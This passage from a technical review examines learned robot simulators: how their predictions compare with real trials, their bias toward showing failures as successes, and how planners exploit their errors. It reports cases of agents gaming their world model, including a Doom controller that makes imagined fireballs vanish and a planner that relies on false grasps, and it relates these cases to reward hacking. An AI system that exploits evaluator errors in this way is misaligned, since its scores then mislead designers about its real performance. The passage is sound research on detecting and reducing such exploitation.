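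The benchmark started with more than 100 test set-ups, drawn from Atari games, simulated robots and simple control problems. Its "real" outcomes therefore come from other simulators, which can run five alternatives from exactly the same starting point. As Reka notes, the sequences are fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how a simulator performs when an agent keeps reacting to new observations. Five options are also far fewer than the thousands a planner may compare, and a larger search is more likely to find a plan whose simulated outcome is much better than its real one.

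### When the future tasks are unknown

Developers train a general-purpose simulator without knowing every task it will have to serve. Only the true model gives correct one-step updates for every policy and every value function, and no learned model of a kitchen will come close to being one. Yu and colleagues therefore consider a single score for all uses hard to defend, and they ask developers to declare which tasks, policies, actions and time horizon a model is meant for. If a leaderboard needs one number, they suggest giving zero to any model that fails a threshold on the effects of actions, outcomes or ranking, however good its video looks.

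Real tasks may demand less of a model than the worst case because their scores depend on some of the same outcomes. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that a model adequate for several value functions is also adequate for every weighted sum of them. Suppose a kitchen simulator correctly predicts how often each grip breaks the glass and how often it causes a splash. If the owner raises the penalty for a splash from 2 points to 20, the middle grip drops from 6.8 points to −11.2, and the planner switches to the rim pinch, which still scores 4. The simulator doesn't need retraining. It couldn't account for a new penalty for noise, however, because it doesn't predict noise.

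Developers can also have a model predict more than its present task requires. Dreamer reconstructs details such as the pattern on a tray, which becomes useful if someone later asks the robot to use the striped tray. But a model trained this way can still miss a hairline crack in a glass, because the crack covers only a few pixels and the model can reproduce the image almost perfectly without it.

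Much of the checking therefore has to wait until the task is known. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for each feature and for critical events, so that later users can look up the errors that matter for their task. For physical robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum test on a few tabletop tasks. Researchers would reset each scene to try different actions from the same starting point, compare three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans that the model rates highest.

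## How learned simulators compare with real robots

Testing a robot policy on a physical robot is slow. Evaluating the OpenVLA policy, for example, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GigaWorld-1*). If developers could run such trials in a learned simulator, they would need the robot only for occasional checks. Several teams have therefore compared video simulators with physical robots. Some found that simulated success rates closely match real ones, while others found that simulators often get the result of an action wrong, though both can be true of the same simulator.

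### From motor commands to predicted video

An *action-conditioned video model* takes camera images and a sequence of motor commands, and generates video of what the cameras would record if the robot carried out the commands. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one that, like Dreamer 4's world model, predicts the next compressed image from the last few and the robot's commands. A decoder then turns each prediction into a full picture. The researchers added a little noise to the earlier images during training to prepare the model to work from its own imperfect predictions. The simulator ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. People can also control the simulated robot to record demonstrations, and policies trained on these did about as well as policies trained on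 the same amount of real data.

Researchers test a learned simulator in two ways. In a *closed loop*, the policy chooses each command from the latest predicted image, as it would with a real camera. In a *replay*, the simulator receives commands that a real robot has already carried out, so researchers can compare its predictions with the real video. This makes replay easier to check, but the commands can reveal the result. For example, if the robot went back for a second grasp, the first one probably failed. Closed-loop commands don't contain such hints, but a small error in one predicted image can lead the policy to choose different commands from then on.

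At the end, a person or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Using a model for this adds some errors. Ma and colleagues trained one whose scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, matched those of human raters for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos.

### Veo and 1,600 real trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) turned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 into a robot simulator. Veo 2 normally makes videos from written descriptions. After further training on robot recordings, it could start from a camera image and generate video that followed a given sequence of robot poses. It generated the overhead, side and two wrist views as four tiles of one picture.

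The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In the main comparison, eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tasks covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated episode started from the real robot's first camera images and ran in a closed loop for eight seconds. People then marked it a success or a failure.

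To check the ranking of policies, the team used a measure called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, it finds the largest real gap in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it. It then averages these gaps:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

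Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the result is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The measure doesn't account for all three predictions being much too low.

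Veo's results were similar to those in this example. It ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly in line with them.

The team then tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up to the starting picture, and built matching scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and a new object most. Across these conditions, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. In one video, the simulated robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana, which may explain why new objects caused trouble. Policies were harder to compare with new objects because all the policies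 did badly.

A simulator can also show dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one simulated episode, the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led the gripper to touch a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. The real robot behaved the same way when the team rebuilt these scenes with props. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but these examples don't establish how many it misses.

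### HF-WM and DreamTrue

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that their simulator, HF-WM, closely predicted the real success rates of six robot policies. The policies came from RoboArena, a project that ranks general-purpose robot policies by their performance in real trials, and each had attempted the same 90 sessions. HF-WM generated a video of each session from the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one session.

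Six policies are a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to nearly 1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *DreamTrue*, but their "real" results came from RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator. Four policies supplied 240 action sequences from three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting, and people judged the predicted videos. Predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points for a baseline model and 7.1 for the paper's own model, DreamTrue. Each combination of policy, task and setting had only ten sequences, so one wrong outcome could change a success rate by ten points.

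The baseline did worst with weak policies, because it showed robots completing grasps that had failed. Its fitted line predicts a score of about 18% for a policy with a real success rate of 10%, close to the 19% that ProWorld's simulator would have given it.

### Right about the arm, wrong about the object

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with reality one attempt at a time. The benchmark, released in October, replays commands from 335 recorded episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Human hands and two kinds of robot performed the tasks. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which about 40% fail.

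For each attempt, the benchmark has a list of simple statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper is holding a cup. The outcome score is the average share of these statements that a vision-language model finds true of the predicted video. A separate alignment score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths. The researchers tested seven models in all, five of them on a robot called AgiBot G2:

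| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, first 30 seconds | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

Every model did worse over the full episode. Cosmos 3 ranked second in alignment over 30 seconds but fourth over two minutes, so a short test can be unreliable for judging long predictions. GE-Sim 2.0 did best throughout. It draws the commanded hand positions onto the camera image, which may help it follow those positions, but it had also trained on an earlier AgiBot robot.

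The overall alignment scores don't show how much better the simulators predicted the arm than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Objects scored lower than arms or hands for every model in every setting, probably because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while an object's movement also depends on contact, weight and friction. In one example, the predicted arm followed its real path fairly closely, but a drawer that the real robot had closed was still open in the video.

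Before the test on AgiBot G2, the researchers trained these models on 1,779 episodes from that robot, and about a fifth of the attempts failed or were clumsy. Including some failures in the training data was not enough to make the predictions reliable. But the outcome score combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model predicted success for an attempt that failed.

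### Failed grasps that become successes

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, tested for this error directly. They took commands that had succeeded and changed them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or overshooting the object. The starting image stayed the same. They define *optimism bias* as

$$\text{OB} = P(\text{the video shows success} \mid \text{the action should fail}).$$

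A model with a bias of 0 always shows the failure, and a model with a bias of 1 always replaces it with a success. The team tested 12 versions of various models. The table shows six of them, with the share of failures that each one preserved, which is 1 − OB:

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on successes | 92.0% | 23.1% |
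| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on successes | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0% | 35.9% |

Further training on successful recordings made DreamDojo much better at normal tasks, but it made the smaller version worse at showing failures. The larger version was already poor at showing them. Wan 2.1 and Kling are general video generators that received the actions as written descriptions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with DreamDojo's. Wan 2.1 reproduced the most failures, but it completed only 58% of normal tasks, and a model that often fails to show a completed task will also show fewer false successes.

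Yang and colleagues assumed the altered commands would fail and didn't run them on a robot. Automatic judges scored the videos and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the tendency exists than of how large it is.

Learned simulators are also too optimistic when they run in a closed loop with a policy. Ma and colleagues compared their simulator, GigaWorld-1, with three entries from a public competition on four real-robot tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries into a container. The competition entries often overestimated how well the policies would do. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real success rates, but Ma and colleagues still consider optimism about contact-related failures a problem to solve.

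Ma and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.78 between a simulator's visual fidelity and its overall score for evaluating policies. Part of this correlation is built in, because the score gives extra credit for clean, undistorted video. That may partly explain why it is so much higher than the correlation of 0.36 between video quality and planning success on WorldArena. Measures of background stability correlated negatively with the overall score, because a video in which nothing moves does well on them.

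### Where the optimism comes from

People who record robot demonstrations usually try to succeed, and they often discard the attempts that fail. A video model trained on these recordings learns that when a gripper closes near a glass, the glass rises. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting prediction as a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{image}, \text{action}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{image}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{image}, \text{action})$$

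The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second adjusts for the particular action. If nearly all the recordings show success, the first can outweigh the second.

Suppose 98 of 100 recorded grasps succeed, and a gripper that looks slightly off-centre is ten times as common in failed grasps as in successful ones. The overall odds of success are 49 to 1, and an off-centre gripper lowers them to 49 to 10. A model trained on these recordings therefore gives an off-centre grasp an 83% chance of success. That is correct for the people who made the recordings, who usually got the depth and angle right even when the gripper looked off-centre. For a weak policy that fails half the time, the odds would be 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. The driving models that rarely predicted collisions also had few failures in their training data.

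Tu et al. and Li et al. each trained a model on failures without recording more of them. They altered the commands from existing demonstrations and had the model generate several videos for each altered version. Automatic scorers gave higher scores to videos that looked physically possible, and training made such videos more likely. For example, a video in which an object rises after the gripper has missed it gets a low score. Tu et al. also rewarded videos for following the altered commands.

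In a test with 160 altered action sequences, people found faulty interactions in 48% of DreamTrue's videos before this training and 6% afterwards. But they could only catch mistakes that looked wrong. A video of a glass staying on the table looks plausible even if the real gripper would have lifted the glass.

The reason Veo underestimated success is less clear. Choromanski and colleagues say that it had difficulty simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and they show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another one. Such glitches may explain the underestimate, since they probably prevent more successes than they create when every step of a task has to go right. In a closed loop, a distorted image could also make the policy abandon a grasp that would have worked.

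### Accurate averages and wrong outcomes

A little algebra shows how a simulator can rank policies well and still get many outcomes wrong. Let $s$ be a policy's real success rate. Let $g$ be the share of real successes that the simulator shows as failures, and $h$ the share of real failures that it shows as successes. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat{s} = s(1-g) + (1-s)h = h + (1-g-h)\,s.$$

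Suppose a simulator predicts failure for 20% of real successes ($g$) and success for 10% of real failures ($h$). Policies that really succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time will then score 66%, 45% and 24%. The ranking is right and the correlation is 1, but the simulator gets 18%, 15% and 12% of the individual outcomes wrong. It also underestimates the two stronger policies and overestimates the weakest. Veo's low predictions suggest that its main error was predicting failure for real successes. The main error of DreamTrue's baseline was predicting success for real failures.

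The ranking is reliable only if $g$ and $h$ are similar across all policies. The simulator may wrongly predict success more often for a policy that narrowly misses the glass than for one that never reaches it, and the near-miss policy could then rank above a better one in simulation.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. DreamTrue overestimated success by 0.42 points on average, which is one extra success in 240 sequences. But its average error of 7.1 points means it got at least 17 of those outcomes wrong. By the same calculation, HF-WM got at least 13 of its 540 outcomes wrong. The true number could be much higher, because a false success in one session cancels a false failure in another.

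The studies also tested different models. HF-WM is a version of Cosmos 3 with extra training, including the training on altered commands, so it may well predict individual outcomes better than the Cosmos 3 model that Duan and colleagues tested.

Accurate averages are enough for a developer comparing two policies, but a planner has to judge individual plans, and most of the plans in a wide search may be bad. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 candidate plans would work. With the error rates above, the simulator would show success for 16 of them, and also for 98 of the 980 plans that would fail. A plan that looked successful would then have only a 14% chance of working, and the chance would be lower still if the planner favoured grasps that succeed only in the simulator.

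Most of these comparisons used actions that policies had chosen without consulting the simulator, so they don't test actions chosen with its help. Tu and colleagues came closest to testing this in a separate experiment on 90 simulated tasks. At each decision, the policy π0.5 proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted their results, and another model picked the sequence whose predicted result looked best. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. HF-WM was therefore accurate enough to help a little in choosing among four proposals from a trained policy, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's planner simulated 8,000 actions before each movement.

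## How planners exploit a simulator's errors

The fourth premise of the argument for acting through a simulator was that the plan that scores highest in simulation is also good in reality. Random errors weaken this premise a little, because choosing the highest of many scores favours plans whose scores are too high by chance. Errors about what actions do can weaken it much more, because a planner can construct a whole plan that relies on them.

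### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all really worth 0 points. The simulator's score for each plan is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 is not, because the planner picked it for being high. It averages about 2.5. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for the highest of $n$ such scores:

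$$\big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n)+0.942\big)^4$$

The overestimate grows slowly, from 0.85 with 3 plans to 1.5 with 10, 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million.

In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts Smith and Winkler gave this effect its name. Anyone who regularly picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $a$ be the plan that scores highest in simulation and $b$ the plan that is really best. As before, $J$ is a plan's real value and $\hat{J}$ is the simulator's score for it. Then

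$$\hat{J}(a)-J(a)\;\ge\;\hat{J}(a)-J(b)\;\ge\;\hat{J}(b)-J(b).$$

The first step holds because $b$'s true value is at least as high as $a$'s, and the second because $a$ scored at least as high as $b$. The scores are unbiased, so the last difference averages zero, and the first difference therefore averages zero or more.

The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. If three plans are really worth −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The overestimates in the original paper were 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation.

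An error that affects every plan equally does less harm. Suppose two equally good plans each receive a score that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks a plan with such a score. If both plans share the same error, the chosen score is too high only half the time and is correct on average.

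A planner can also reduce random error by simulating each plan many times and averaging the results. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that with normal errors, the winner's average overestimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. With 100 rollouts per plan instead of one, the overestimate would fall from 2.5 points to 0.25. But averaging removes only the errors that vary between rollouts. If a simulator predicts in every rollout that a wet glass is as easy to grip as a dry one, the average will contain the same error.

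### From disappointment to a worse choice

When all 100 plans are equally good, picking the one with the highest simulated score does no harm unless the planner also has a better option whose value is certain. Suppose the robot could leave the glass alone and ask its owner for help, which is worth exactly 1 point. The highest of the 100 simulated scores will almost certainly exceed 1, so the robot will nearly always carry out a plan worth 0 instead. This matters most for actions that the robot can't undo, where waiting is often the safe alternative.

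The planner also tends to choose plans with unreliable scores. Suppose 90 of the plans resemble the simulator's training recordings, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. If each unfamiliar plan is worth one point less than a familiar one, an unfamiliar plan will still score highest nearly three times in four. The planner therefore usually chooses a worse plan, even though the simulator is unbiased about every plan.

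### Errors that a plan can use again and again

When a simulator is wrong about how the world works, the error recurs whenever a plan reaches the same situation, so a planner can exploit it repeatedly. Random noise, by contrast, raises a plan's score by chance in a single evaluation.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each plate it puts in a rack, and each plate takes five steps, so it can earn 6 points in 30 steps. Its simulator makes one mistake: it predicts that tapping a racked plate against the rack makes another plate appear in the rack. The best plan in simulation is to rack one plate and tap it 25 times, for 26 points. In reality, this plan earns 1 point. Recordings of people racking plates would contain almost no such taps, so the simulator would look nearly perfect when tested against them.

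The two kinds of error also grow at different rates. If each step's predicted reward is off by 0.1 in a random direction, the total over 100 steps is typically off by about 1 point, because most of the errors cancel. Even the most overestimated of 100 such plans will be only about 2.5 points too high. But if a plan can stay where the error is always +0.1, its total over 100 steps will be 10 points too high.

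A policy that trains inside a simulator has many more chances to find places where the simulator is wrong than a planner that searches once. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the simulated experience follows the current policy, so errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. If the simulator stays the same while the policy changes, it fails most often in the states the new policy visits.

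### The Doom agent that stopped the monsters firing

Ha and Schmidhuber documented an early example in their 2018 experiment with the game Doom, in which an agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the game. They trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

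In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller found them easily because it could read the world model's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

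Their remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. A temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into each predicted image. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then ran it 100 times in the real game. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation after each:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
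| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect scores in the world model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. Too much randomness made the imagined game so hard that the controller learned less.

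Anyone who chose the temperature by the score in the world model would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only by testing the controllers in the real game.

The result at 0.10 is not really exploitation, though, because the world model had too little randomness to ever switch to a future in which a monster fires, whatever the agent did. Any controller would have scored well, so training did not favor one that dodged. The disappearing fireballs are the clearer example, because the controller's own movements caused that error.

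### Grasps that succeed only in the simulator

Robot world models make a similar mistake when they show failed grasps as successes. *WoVR* (2026) warns that a policy trained in such a model receives false success signals.

Such errors reduce the benefit of training in a world model but do not necessarily cancel it. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares several ways of training a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The original policy succeeded 48.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning in a world model raised this to 56.8% with an existing method, WMPO, and to 63.7% with a method designed to account for false predictions.

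In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) traced the problem to a specific kind of grasp and tried to fix it. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that learns to improve plans. It starts with a plan to do nothing, and a world model predicts the result. A learned value function estimates how many steps would then remain to the goal, and calculates how a small change to each action would alter that estimate. RP1 uses these results to revise the plan, and repeats the process eight times. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method in the same tests.

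During training, the world model stays fixed and RP1 learns to make whatever revisions lower the predicted number of steps. If a wrong prediction makes the goal look closer, training reinforces the revisions that produce that prediction. In one task, a simulated arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a target. Sommer and Schilling looked at the failures and found that LeWorldModel, one of their two world models, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed. They had limited RP1's actions to roughly the range in the recorded demonstrations, but this did not prevent the false grasps.

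Better search can't fix such a prediction, so they corrected the world model. They ran the trained planner in the actual task environment and recorded 3,600 episodes, including its failures. They mixed these equally with the original data, trained the world model further on the mixture, and then retrained RP1. (The environment was a physics simulator, so the failures were real only in the sense that they happened outside the world model.)

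The table gives success rates for goals 25 steps away. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so the adjusted rate is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gained.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, one round of correction | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, two rounds of correction | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

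The false grasps became much less common in LeWorldModel, but its gain of 2.3 points amounts to only three or four extra successes in the 150 test episodes. The other world model, PLDM, improved more but needed a second round. On the episodes the researchers used to choose between rounds, it scored 83.3% after the first and 90.3% after the second. LeWorldModel gained nothing from a second round. Sommer and Schilling say the procedure reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that they can't yet predict when exploitation will return.

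Even before the correction, RP1 succeeded 92.7% of the time with LeWorldModel, compared with 80.0% for the cross-entropy method using the same model and value function. A planner can exploit some of a simulator's errors and still choose better actions overall than a less effective planner.

### Exploitation as a reversed preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition and asks whether any imperfect model can avoid the problem. A simulator is *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the opposite order from reality:

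$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi).$$

The robot with the wet glass is an example. The simulator correctly scored pinching the rim at 4 points, but it scored gripping the middle at 6.8 when the true value was −1.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy that differs from it by small changes in action probabilities. Suppose the policies in the set don't all have the same value in reality, and don't all have the same value in the simulator. Then the simulator's ranking of the set either matches the real ranking exactly or puts some pair in the wrong order.

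The theorem rules out a useful kind of model, one that is coarse but never misleading. Such a model might rate two grips as equal when one is slightly better, but it would never rank the worse one higher. With a rich set of policies, a model that rates some unequal policies as equal must also rank others in the wrong order.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose the robot approaches slowly with probability $x$ and grips the middle with probability $y$. At the current policy, raising $x$ adds 2 points of real value per unit and raising $y$ adds 1. The simulator swaps these rates, predicting 1 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. Raising either probability therefore increases both the real and the predicted value. But if $x$ rises by 0.01 and $y$ falls by 0.01, the real value rises by about 0.01 while the predicted value falls by about 0.01, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

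A change of this kind exists unless the real and predicted values rise most steeply in the same direction. Avoiding a reversal therefore requires the two directions to match at every policy in the region. Because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, a match throughout a small region extends to all policies. The predicted value would then stay constant wherever the real value does and rise wherever it rises, so the simulator would rank every policy correctly.

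### Wrong models and wrong rewards

The definition follows an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues called two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking exploits errors in the score, while model exploitation exploits errors in the predictions, and either kind of error can occur without the other.

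Transition probabilities require different mathematics from rewards. Doubling every reward doubles a policy's value, but changing a transition probability affects where the policy goes next and everything that follows. Probabilities also can't be negative and must add up to 1, constraints that don't apply to rewards. The proof for reward hacking relied on the simpler structure of rewards and doesn't work for transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a more general argument that covers both cases.

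The paper also proves that for any case of model exploitation, there is a wrong reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. However, a wrong model cannot reproduce every reversal that a wrong reward function causes. For example, if a robot earns a point for pressing a green button, whatever state it is in, a wrong reward function could favour the red button instead. No error in the model's predictions of what happens after the press could change which button earns the point.

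The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies to compare. Under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward function that avoids reversals without ranking every policy correctly. The paper shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to world models. In its counterexample, one policy earns a point at every step, one never earns any, and a third always falls in between. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so the guarantee fails only because there is no imperfect ranking to find, and a planner has nothing to exploit. Whether finite sets are safe in other cases remains an open question.

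### The safe horizon

A reversal does little harm if the two policies have nearly the same value. The paper therefore defines a stricter condition, *ε-exploitation*, in which one policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator. Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the simulator is at each step and how far ahead the policies are evaluated.

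The per-step error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states:

$$\delta=\max_{s,a}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\big|\hat{p}(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

If a grip slips 3% of the time and the simulator predicts 2%, the error for that grip is 0.01. The *effective horizon* is $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of the weights on all future rewards. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, it is 10 steps.

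A standard result called the *simulation lemma* connects these quantities to the error in a policy's value. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator predicts them correctly, then

$$|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\delta\,h^2.$$

The horizon appears squared because a wrong next state can affect all the reward still to come, which is up to about $h$, and the simulator can make such a mistake at each of about $h$ steps. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaced this with the smallest bound that always holds:

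$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

For a horizon of 11 and a per-step error of 0.01, the older bound is 1.1 and the new one is exactly 1.

For ε-exploitation, the simulator has to undervalue the better policy, overvalue the worse one, or both, by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total. Neither error can exceed $B$, so this is impossible if $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving for the longest horizon that meets this condition gives the *safe horizon*:

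$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A per-step error of 0.01 guarantees a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 guarantees 101, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 lengthens the guaranteed horizon about ninefold.

A simple case reaches the limit exactly. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step that it holds a glass, and nothing after dropping it. One grip never slips and another has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, but the simulator swaps their slip rates. With an effective horizon of 11, the secure grip is actually worth 11 points and the other 10, while the simulator predicts the reverse. At any longer horizon, the two values would differ by more than 1 point.

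### What the guarantee requires

The formula uses the largest error over every state and action, not the average. When LeWorldModel predicted that a missed cube would stick to the gripper, it assigned nearly all of the probability to the wrong next state, so $\delta$ was close to 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is only 2 steps, however accurate the model is everywhere else. Engineers also can't measure the largest error by testing on recordings, because the recordings may not include the worst case.

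The tolerance also depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards run from −50 for a broken glass to 10 for one on the tray, a tolerance of 1 in the formula corresponds to 60 points, the full range. To keep reversals below 3 points, $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.05. The guarantee then covers fewer than 3 steps with a per-step error of 0.01, and about 23 steps with an error of 0.0001.

A planner can lose more than $\varepsilon$ even within the safe horizon. The condition excludes only cases in which the simulator scores the worse policy clearly higher, and a planner will act on a slightly higher score or a tie. Suppose one grip never slips and another has a 2% chance of slipping at each step, but the simulator predicts 1% for both. The error is 0.01 for each grip, so 11 steps count as safe for a tolerance of 1. The simulator scores the grips equally, and if the planner picks the second, it gets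 about 9.2 points instead of 11. The loss cannot exceed $2B$, which is 2 points here.

However, a horizon beyond the safe limit may cause no trouble. The paper gives two small examples of exploitable models with an effective horizon of 10. The first had a per-step error of 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66 points, against a theoretical maximum of 8.8. The second had a smaller per-step error, 0.64, but a larger reversal of 4.35 points, against a maximum of 8.5. A third model, which only blurred the true probabilities, had an error of 0.14 and produced no reversal among the policies compared.

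### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but a planner may never find it. A planner that uses a simulator to choose among eight proposals from a trained policy makes only a few comparisons, and the simulator may get all of them right. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the reversal is, or whether it involves policies that anyone would want to use.

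The paper extends the result to sets that contain only near-optimal policies, so discarding the bad ones doesn't remove every reversal. But if every policy in a set is within 0.1 points of the best, choosing the worse of two lowers the score by at most 0.1 points.

The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a simulator that observes the full state. A robot arm can take infinitely many positions, and its cameras show only part of the scene. The paper leaves these cases to future work. The imagined grasps suggest that simulators may well be just as exploitable in these cases, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

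The theorem therefore does not refute the fourth premise, which requires only that the top-ranked plan be good, not that the simulator rank every pair of plans correctly. Whether the premise holds depends on the size of the errors that a particular search can reach. The Doom controller at a temperature of 0.50 scored below random play, while RP1 still completed more than 90% of its tasks with a model that predicted grasps that did not happen.

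### Searching less with a poor model

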